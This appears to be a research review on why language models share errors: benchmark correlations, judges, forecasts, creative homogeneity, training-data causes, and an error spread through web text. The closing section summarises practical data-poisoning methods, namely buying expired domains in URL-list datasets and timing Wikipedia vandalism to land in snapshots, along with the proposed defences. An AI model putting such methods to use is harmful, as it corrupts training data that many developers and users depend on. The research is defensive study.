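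In a third experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones. The larger model generally improved more when its mistakes before this training were less like the smaller model's. The researchers note that all these results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

### Allowing for hard questions

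CAPA adjusts for accuracy but assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options equally likely to be chosen, so differences in difficulty alone can raise the score. To see how much this matters, Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the data from both leaderboards in Kim's study in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Garg also worked on Kim's study.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the probability that model j answers item i correctly as

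Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the estimates also reflect how tempting each wrong option is. They then looked for correlations in what the formula did not predict.

On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some remained, and the models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who built them rather than which subjects they were good at.

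The HELM result does not show that those models err independently. The formula has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so it cannot distinguish a blind spot that all the models share from a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing only the OpenAI models on HELM, which appeared uncorrelated with one another until the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that the HELM data are not enough to answer the question.

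The multiple-choice format can also lead models to make the same mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement among better models.

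### Results for newer models

The leaderboard data come from models that are now old, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%) of 330 competition mathematics problems with no answer options. Chen had predicted only about 2% from the correlations between pairs of models, which do not determine how often a whole group fails. Some of the 17 failures may be due to flaws in the answer key or the automatic marking, since either would count against every model.

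In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found that errors were only modestly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. On a mixture of four fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested still newer models as judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The table gives results for 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety. The table uses the first section's formula for the effective number of independent judges.

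| Judges | Test | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 |
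| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 |

On RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

Wrong labels could account for part of the correlation between judges' errors. If 4% of the labels in a test are wrong, and each judge independently makes real mistakes on another 4% of pairs, every judge would appear to be wrong on about 8% of pairs, which is roughly the rate on RewardBench. The correlation between their apparent errors would be about 0.48. As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

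Hossain and colleagues used the small open models to measure difficulty, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among the stronger models' errors. But the small models' errors were almost unrelated to those of the stronger models, with a correlation of 0.07, so the small models are a poor guide to which pairs are hard for the stronger ones.

Agents that carry out multi-step tasks also share errors. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents judged whether 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws were real. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All four were wrong about 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Around half of the 574 came from a single code repository. Without it, the agents shared 309 errors, compared with about 65 expected. All four had the same search tools and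 20-step limit, which may have led them to miss the same evidence.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the trend towards more similar errors. Claude and Gemini were the two best models in the study, but the sizes of their answers' deviations had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks. The average correlation among the weaker models was 0.90. Because this measure compares only the size of deviations, it doesn't show whether two models gave the same wrong answer, and one pair of strong models is too few to establish a pattern.

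GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are the newest models in any of these comparisons. Nobody seems to have measured error correlations yet for models released in the last months of 2026.

### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All of the questions had been resolved between 2019 and 2025. A forecast's error was the probability that the model gave minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Putting this into the formula for effective numbers gives

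3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) = 1.18,

so the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The models might have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78.

These correlations are not good evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. If two people say "50%" before each of 100 coin tosses, their errors will be perfectly correlated, though neither has made a mistake. The correlation can be high even when the guesses are independent. If half of the outcomes are yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If two people's guesses vary independently and at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, each person's guesses have a variance of 0.04. The correlation between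 their errors would then be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

Spiro notes that earlier research on human forecasters usually found error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A fairer comparison would measure people's errors on the same 568 questions. The average forecasts are better evidence of a shared mistake, because all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted the results of 104 football matches, and the probabilities they gave had an average correlation of 0.94. Their combined forecasts were barely better than the average model's. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because any competent forecaster will favour the stronger team.

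### Estimates

Fermi questions ask for quantities that people can usually only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 such questions and collected 2.5 million answers. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights and included versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that is 100 times too high has an error of 2.

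When errors were averaged for each model on each question, the mean correlation between models was 0.83. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to extremes gave 0.64 to 0.67.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at about two million. This alone would make their errors correlate, but removing the trend still left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, but mistakes in the answer key don't seem to be the main explanation. They flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer, and leaving these out changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

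Combining 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been scattered at random around the truth. Groups of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of one of those models, but no mixed group had less error than the most accurate model.

### Open-ended writing

A poem or slogan can't be wrong in the way an estimate can, but different models might still produce the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers scored how similar two answers were using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content usually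 get a score closer to 1.

Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

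Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the randomly paired answers were mostly replies to different requests. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more alike because they share a topic. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison using the original answers from 43 of the models. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. In one of the original experiments, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8. The models therefore seem to repeat ideas, but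 much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

The reanalysis also contradicts the claim about two clusters, because the models' answers were highly concentrated on one image, the river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had another model label what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In the original data from the 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

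Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, because neither study measured how much people's answers vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might only be reflecting what humans write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other studies have compared models with people, and their results suggest that models are less varied. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after they allowed for differences in the structure of the answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language and by every measure of similarity,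 though there were only about 90 human answers per language.

Embedding scores are also an imperfect measure of whether two answers express the same idea. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, and the embedding scores correlated with their ratings at only 0.40. BLEU, a much simpler measure that counts shared words and phrases, reached 0.61. Across 279 questions, the 18 models in that study tended to express the same meanings in different words.

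## Is shared training data the cause of the shared mistakes?

Shared training data probably causes some of the mistakes that language models share, but nobody can yet say how many. In experiments with simple prediction models, training on the same examples usually made them fail together more often. The evidence for commercial language models is indirect, because their developers don't disclose the training data and outsiders can't retrain the models without it.

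### Rival explanations

Language models from different companies often have similar designs as well as overlapping pretraining data. Many have also learned from similar instruction datasets, and researchers usually test them with the same questions and prompts. Any of these could lead them to make the same mistakes.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Hard questions | See whether people, or models trained on unrelated data, miss the same questions |
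| Wrong answer keys | Have experts correct the key and measure the agreement again |
| Rising accuracy | Compare pairs of models that are equally accurate |
| Similar architecture | Train models with different designs on the same data |
| Common prompts | Vary the wording and the order of the options from model to model |
| Similar post-training | Compare base models with their post-trained versions |
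| Shared pretraining data | Train otherwise identical models on different text |

Some of these causes overlap. A question may be hard for every model because the web contains little accurate text about it, so adjusting for difficulty could remove part of the effect of shared data.

### Errors that retraining can't remove

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often several models trained on one dataset all get the same case wrong. Its theory covers yes-or-no classifiers and distinguishes errors caused by the data from errors caused by chance in training.

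Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, which a program generates from a number called a seed. If an error depends on the seed, most other seeds would have given the right answer, so several models trained with different seeds are unlikely to all be wrong. But if the data lack the information needed for a right answer, most seeds lead to the same error, and retraining on the same data doesn't help.

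Suppose that creditworthy people of a certain kind make up a fraction p of loan applicants. A random sample of n applicants contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a group makes up a proportion of 0.001 of the population, the probability that a random sample includes none of its members is 0.37 for a sample of 1,000 and 0.007 for a sample of 5,000. When the group is missing, nothing in the data distinguishes its members from people who would default, so every model trained on that sample may reject them. The models could still be very accurate overall, because the group is so small.

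Sharing data does not always make it more likely that every model misses the same group. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 loan applicants. If five lenders each collect their own random sample of 1,000 applicants, the chance that all five samples lack the group is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. If all five use the same sample of 1,000, the chance is 37%. But if they pool their samples and all train on the same 5,000 applicants, it is about 0.7% again. Common Crawl gives small developers far more text than they could collect themselves, so sharing it may prevent some gaps. However, the calculation assumes random sampling, and Common Crawl favours sites with many links, so text from a poorly linked community could stay scarce however large the archive grows.

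Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can always avoid this problem. In their worst case, the training sample omits the only input whose correct answer is "yes". A model that is accurate overall can answer "yes" to only a few unseen inputs, so several models will probably all miss the correct one, even if they guess differently. Reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

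They also prove that new seeds can help when a training method is stable, meaning that with a fixed seed it usually gives the same answer whichever sample it learns from. Let q be the chance that one model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ be the largest chance that two samples lead to different answers under the same seed. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples, k models trained with fresh seeds all fail with probability at most

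(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, three models would all fail together at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples.

A shared base model is another source of joint errors. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 20% error rate on some case and the other half lead to no errors, so the average error rate is 10%. Two models fine-tuned from separately trained bases would both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they had the same base, they would both fail 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of the time.

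### Training on the same people or different people

Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis on records about people. In census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. They trained all the models either on the same n people or on separate groups of n people. Each model therefore had the same amount of data either way, and the error rates were nearly the same.

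The researchers repeated this with three datasets and four kinds of simple model, averaging 25 runs for each result. Models trained on data from the same people generally failed together more often, although in some comparisons there was no difference or the opposite result. The gap closed as the samples grew, which fits the theory because two large random samples from one population contain almost the same information. This suggests that, for language models, sharing a corpus matters less for topics the web covers thoroughly than for rare topics or errors peculiar to one corpus.

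Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In one experiment, models predicted whether celebrities in photos were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the hypothesis, models trained only on these photos failed together more often than models adapted from CLIP, a base model trained on captioned images from the web. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the photo collection, which CLIP's much larger training set helped the others avoid. If so, shared data still caused the models to fail together, but the data responsible was the smaller photo collection rather than CLIP's training set.

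In experiments with text, the number of weights that models shared was a poor predictor of how often they failed together. Models trained with a method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged failed together about as often as models whose weights could all change during training. Models that kept the whole base fixed and trained only a final layer failed together most often.

### DataDecide

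A better test for language models would vary only the training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models that could be used this way, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion weights) and three seeds. The corpora include C4, Dolma, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, along with versions that use different filters or leave out sources such as Reddit.

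Magnusson and colleagues tested whether results from small models can predict which training corpus is best for a larger one. Rankings from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the better corpus for models with 1 billion weights in about 80% of pairs. The corpora were ranked by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, which doesn't show whether two models missed the same questions.

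The same models could help test whether shared data causes shared errors. The 75 largest models form 75 pairs trained on the same corpus and 2,700 pairs trained on different ones. If it does, the same-corpus pairs should choose the same wrong answer more often. If both kinds of pair do so equally often, hard questions or similar designs would be more likely explanations. Three of the corpora mix DCLM and Dolma in different proportions, so one could also check whether models trained on a larger share of DCLM agree more often with a model trained only on DCLM.

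Even this test would have limits. Most of the corpora come largely from Common Crawl, so it would compare models that share more training data with models that share less, not with models that share none. Models with 1 billion weights also miss many questions that current models answer easily.

### Same text, different training runs

Comparing models trained on the same text shows how much they can differ without any difference in data. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement by how much next-token predictions improve when averaged across several models. They trained some small models separately from the start. Others shared the first part of a training run, then saw the remaining text in different orders.

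Branching late removed much of the disagreement. If two models share a fraction s of their training, the proportion of disagreement lost is roughly

0.857 × s^0.445.

Sharing the first eighth of training removes about a third of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when the researchers branched late and then trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute.

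The models in this experiment learned from the same text whether or not they branched, so the extra agreement came from the shared part of the training run. Two products built on one base model could therefore make similar mistakes even if those mistakes did not come from the base model's data. A study that includes such pairs will overstate the effect of data unless it accounts for the shared training run. The order of the text mattered much less, since changing it as well as the initial weights increased disagreement by only about 4%.

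Comparing seeds cannot reveal mistakes that every model makes, such as repeating a false claim they all learned. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also can't attribute to the data all the error that remains after averaging, because some of it arises when models are too small to learn a pattern.

Research on next-token prediction found that disagreement between models shrinks as they grow, but more slowly than the error that averaging can't remove. If the same were true of test questions, larger models would share a smaller proportion of their mistakes. Studies of multiple-choice tests have instead found that more accurate models share a larger proportion. However, the measures are quite different, and the next-token result depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is unavoidable.

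### Hard questions and rising accuracy

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. All three systems for a task failed on the same items more often than independent systems would have. The researchers ran three tests to see whether the difficulty of the items could explain this.

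In a set of facial expressions that ten people labelled, the systems were more likely to fail together on faces the labellers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some faces that everyone labelled the same way.

Another test used 656 photos of skin lesions, with biopsies to establish which were malignant. When two dermatologists both judged a photo correctly, two AI models failed together about as often as independent models would. When both dermatologists were wrong, the models failed together more often than independent models would. The dermatologists' own errors overlapped even more than the models' errors. The dermatologists had presumably had similar medical training, but they hadn't learned from a shared web archive, so errors can be strongly correlated without one.

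In the third test, Toups and colleagues assumed that every item is either easy or hard and that the systems otherwise fail independently. To match the commercial systems' results, about a quarter of the items had to be around 3.5 times as hard as average. The researchers consider these numbers extreme and conclude that difficulty explains only part of the pattern. They couldn't test the role of shared training data because the companies disclose little about their systems. Their tests also don't measure the effect of wrong answer keys.

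The same study suggests how rising accuracy could make errors more alike. When one system improved, only about 10% of the items it newly got right were ones both its rivals had failed, although such items made up 27% of those it could have fixed. For example, Amazon's sentiment system became more accurate on a set of Chinese reviews between 2020 and 2021, fixing 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong but creating 78 new joint failures. If improvement mostly removes errors that a model makes alone, a larger proportion of its remaining errors will be shared, even if the training data stays the same.

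### Architecture and post-training

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In an appendix, they first tested whether question difficulty explains this trend, grouping questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Similarity was about the same at each level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so they doubt that difficulty is the reason. Difficulty could still have a large effect on the overall level of agreement, as Jo and colleagues found on one leaderboard after also allowing for tempting wrong answers.

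The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because developers used similar instruction datasets. This is plausible, since developers often reuse those datasets, but the researchers did not compare the data. Instruction tuning also changes how models respond to a question's format, which could also make the trend steeper.

A test of the effect of architecture compared two Falcon models of the same size from one developer. One was a transformer, the design behind most language models, which relates each token directly to earlier ones. The other used Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text. The table uses CAPA to show how similar the two models' mistakes are to each other and to those of two transformers from other companies.

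| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The results for base models support this, because the two Falcon models are the most similar pair despite their different designs. But among the instruction-tuned models, transformers from different companies are more alike than the two Falcon models. In both groups, Llama and Mistral are more than twice as similar to the Falcon transformer as to Falcon Mamba. Architecture seems to matter too, though a single Mamba model is weak evidence, and the two Falcon models may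 have had different training data.

### Agreement that data may not explain

Test procedures can produce correlated errors on their own. Ali asked individual models the same questions many times. When each answer had its own random seed, Ali detected no tendency for the answers to particular questions to be right or wrong together. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a round shared a seed or worked examples in the prompt. Each model's knowledge was the same throughout, so the pattern came from the procedure.

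In the comparison of 24 models, Ali reduced the effect of letter preferences by counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in four different orders. After accounting for overall skill, a small correlation remained, which depended largely on two pairs of close relatives, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Ali could no longer detect the correlation after keeping only one model from each group of close relatives. Common training data might explain why these pairs fail together, but Ali did not test this.

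In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from similar evidence. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, and they tended to do worse than expected on the same kinds of question. Fukui writes that the bias is "external to all of them, in the textual corpus from which they all learn", though in the abstract Fukui says only that the findings are consistent with this.

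Fukui did not examine the models' training data, and chose models from four companies partly because they were less likely to share it. When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must give the same answer, so the match adds no evidence beyond the fact that both were wrong. About 75 of the 172 errors concern whether a script is used for religion, and models may interpret that question more broadly than the database used as the answer key does. A general tendency to answer "yes" could also contribute, since wrong "yes" answers outnumbered wrong "no" answers by 3.9 to 1. To support the shared-data explanation, someone would have to find misleading text about these scripts in the training data and show that removing it changes the answers.

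Researchers can also dismiss shared data too quickly. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted. They scored agreement beyond what sentence position and length would predict. The typical pair of models scored 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. Model pairs from different countries scored 0.095 and pairs from the same country 0.090. The researchers describe this difference as being in the wrong direction for a shared-corpus explanation.

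A difference of 0.005 is tiny, and nationality is a poor guide to training data. Chinese and American developers both use Common Crawl, and the Chinese MiniCPM4 models relied on a filter trained partly on OpenHermes. The task also has no right answer, so agreement doesn't mean the models share a mistake. Part of the gap between models and readers could come from the instructions, since every model received the same request and the readers received none, though rewording the request had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices. Pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056 and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe could not separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size.

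### Influence-based attribution

Researchers can try to trace a particular error to the documents that caused it, instead of comparing models. Influence-based attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would have changed if a document had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without that document would be more direct, but too expensive to repeat for millions of documents.

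The classic method uses calculus. Training minimises the total loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training documents. Let a be the gradient of the behaviour being studied, such as the probability of a certain wrong answer, with respect to the weights. Let b be the gradient of the loss on one document, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Removing the document changes the behaviour by approximately

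aᵀH⁻¹b.

For example, a model with one weight can learn the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising half the sum of squared errors. The average is 4, so b for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 5. If the behaviour being studied is the average itself, a is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 10 would change the average by −6/5 = −1.2, while the true change is −1.5.

The estimate is much less reliable for language models. For a model with 1 billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing the document would change the weights only slightly.

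Estimates of a document's influence on a model can fail in practice. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents that made a model with 160 million weights produce toxic text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

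The document scores had mixed several things, including common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning about 2% of them. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency, and targeting the same tokens worked for models of up to 1 billion weights. The training data did cause much of the toxic behaviour, but ranking whole documents was a poor way to find the cause.

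Repeated claims are another difficulty, because removing any one copy might change nothing. Each copy could then receive a low score even though together they caused the error. Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up the scores of individual documents does not give the effect of the group. They also cite work in which the documents that most influenced a factual answer taught the model what kind of answer was likely, without stating the fact itself.

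To test whether two models make the same mistake because of shared data, a researcher could look for passages that strongly influence the mistake in both models, remove them and retrain both. If both models stopped making the mistake, but still made it when similar passages with little influence were removed instead, that would be good evidence that the shared passages caused it. The experiment requires the weights and training data of both models, so outsiders could run it on open models such as Olmo but not on GPT or Claude.

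## Can one bad page on the web reach many models?

A mistake on one web page can probably reach models from several companies, but usually only if other sites copy it or the subject is so obscure that few pages contradict it. The best-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have produced.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

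Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The papers were printed in two columns, and the software that digitised them read straight across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. In the 1959 paper, the left column was about the cell walls of vegetative (growing) bacteria and the right column mentioned electron microscopy.

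The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably from a different cause, mistranslation. Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. A later correction by the publisher MDPI supports this explanation. It changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" in one paper, according to Retraction Watch, a news site about flawed research.

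In November 2022 a pseudonymous Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a published paper. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then found it in several others, mostly with authors from Iran. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. Springer Nature retracted one of them. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

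Magazinov suggested that a language model had learned the phrase from a misread scan and that fraudulent authors had then copied it from the model's output. This can't explain the first Iranian papers, because no language model in 2017 could write a usable scientific paper. Models may have helped the phrase spread in the 2020s, but nobody has shown that the papers from that decade were written with a model. Their writers could also have copied earlier papers or repeated the translation error.

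### What the completion tests show

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued them with the nonsense phrase. Two older models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, did not. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it.

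The researchers compared what OpenAI and others had published about these models' training data and named Common Crawl as the "most likely vector". BERT learned mainly from Wikipedia and GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while GPT-3 learned mostly from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that the team could make this comparison only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3.

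The tests are good evidence that GPT-3 and the later models had learned the phrase somewhere, but it is an inference that they learned it from Common Crawl. GPT-3 has over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, so it is better at memorizing rare phrases, and its training data included books and a larger set of linked pages. GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers instead of the scans. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o could have learned it from either, or from text that an earlier model had written.

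The snippets also made the phrase easy to recall, because they supplied the text around it. Someone who asks a model for ways to examine bacteria might never see the phrase.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for models released in 2026, so it isn't known whether current models still produce the phrase. A new test would be harder to interpret because the phrase now appears in many articles about the error, and a model trained on them could complete the phrase while correctly treating it as a well-known mistake. Researchers would also have to ask the model whether the technique exists. Developers can't easily remove the error with a keyword filter, since the filter would also delete the articles that explain it.

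### Working passwords in a snapshot

Common Crawl also contains passwords that website developers published by accident. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the security company Truffle Security searched 400 terabytes of data from the December 2024 snapshot for passwords and API keys, which are codes that let one program use another's services. The company counted only those that still worked.

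The scan found 11,908 working keys and passwords on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the snapshot. About 63% of the keys and passwords appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms had carelessly used the same key on many clients' sites, which exposed it on many pages.

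The title of Leon's article overstates what the scan found. Truffle Security searched the raw archive, not DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same month as the snapshot, almost certainly too soon for the model to have been trained on it. Older snapshots probably contained similar leaks, but the examples Leon describes were in HTML and JavaScript code, much of which corpus builders discard when they extract the readable text. Leon suspects that training on such examples makes models more likely to write passwords directly into code, but acknowledges that other training data and later fine-tuning also affect what models write.

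A leaked key is easier to deal with than a false claim because the company that issued the key can cancel it even after developers have downloaded the data. Truffle Security and the companies that had issued the keys cancelled or replaced several thousand of them. Those keys are still in every copy of the snapshot, but they no longer work.

### Could someone plant a bad page deliberately?

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change what models learn. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an outsider could exploit two weaknesses to get such material into widely used datasets.

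The first affects datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Each user downloads the content separately, and a page may have changed owners since the list was made. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections of captioned pictures. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected across the datasets they studied. Most of the text corpora discussed so far are less exposed to this problem because their builders distribute the text itself.

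The second weakness affects snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot captures a page before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have inserted malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. The estimate ignores bans and limits on editing speed, which would lower the figure considerably. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one. Any developer who used an affected snapshot would receive the same false text.

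The researchers didn't edit Wikipedia or poison any dataset, and they found no sign that anyone had used the first weakness in practice. They proposed that publishers of address lists include a digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can reject any file that has changed. Six datasets adopted this defence, but it also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed waiting a day before finalising a snapshot. This would give editors time to reverse about 90% of the bad edits that they eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes.

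Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to check them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only information that appears on many sites, but note that an attacker could then target many sites. Some filters already use repetition as a sign of quality. *Olmo 3*, for example, describes the number of copies of a document as a weak signal.

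### The 250-document experiment

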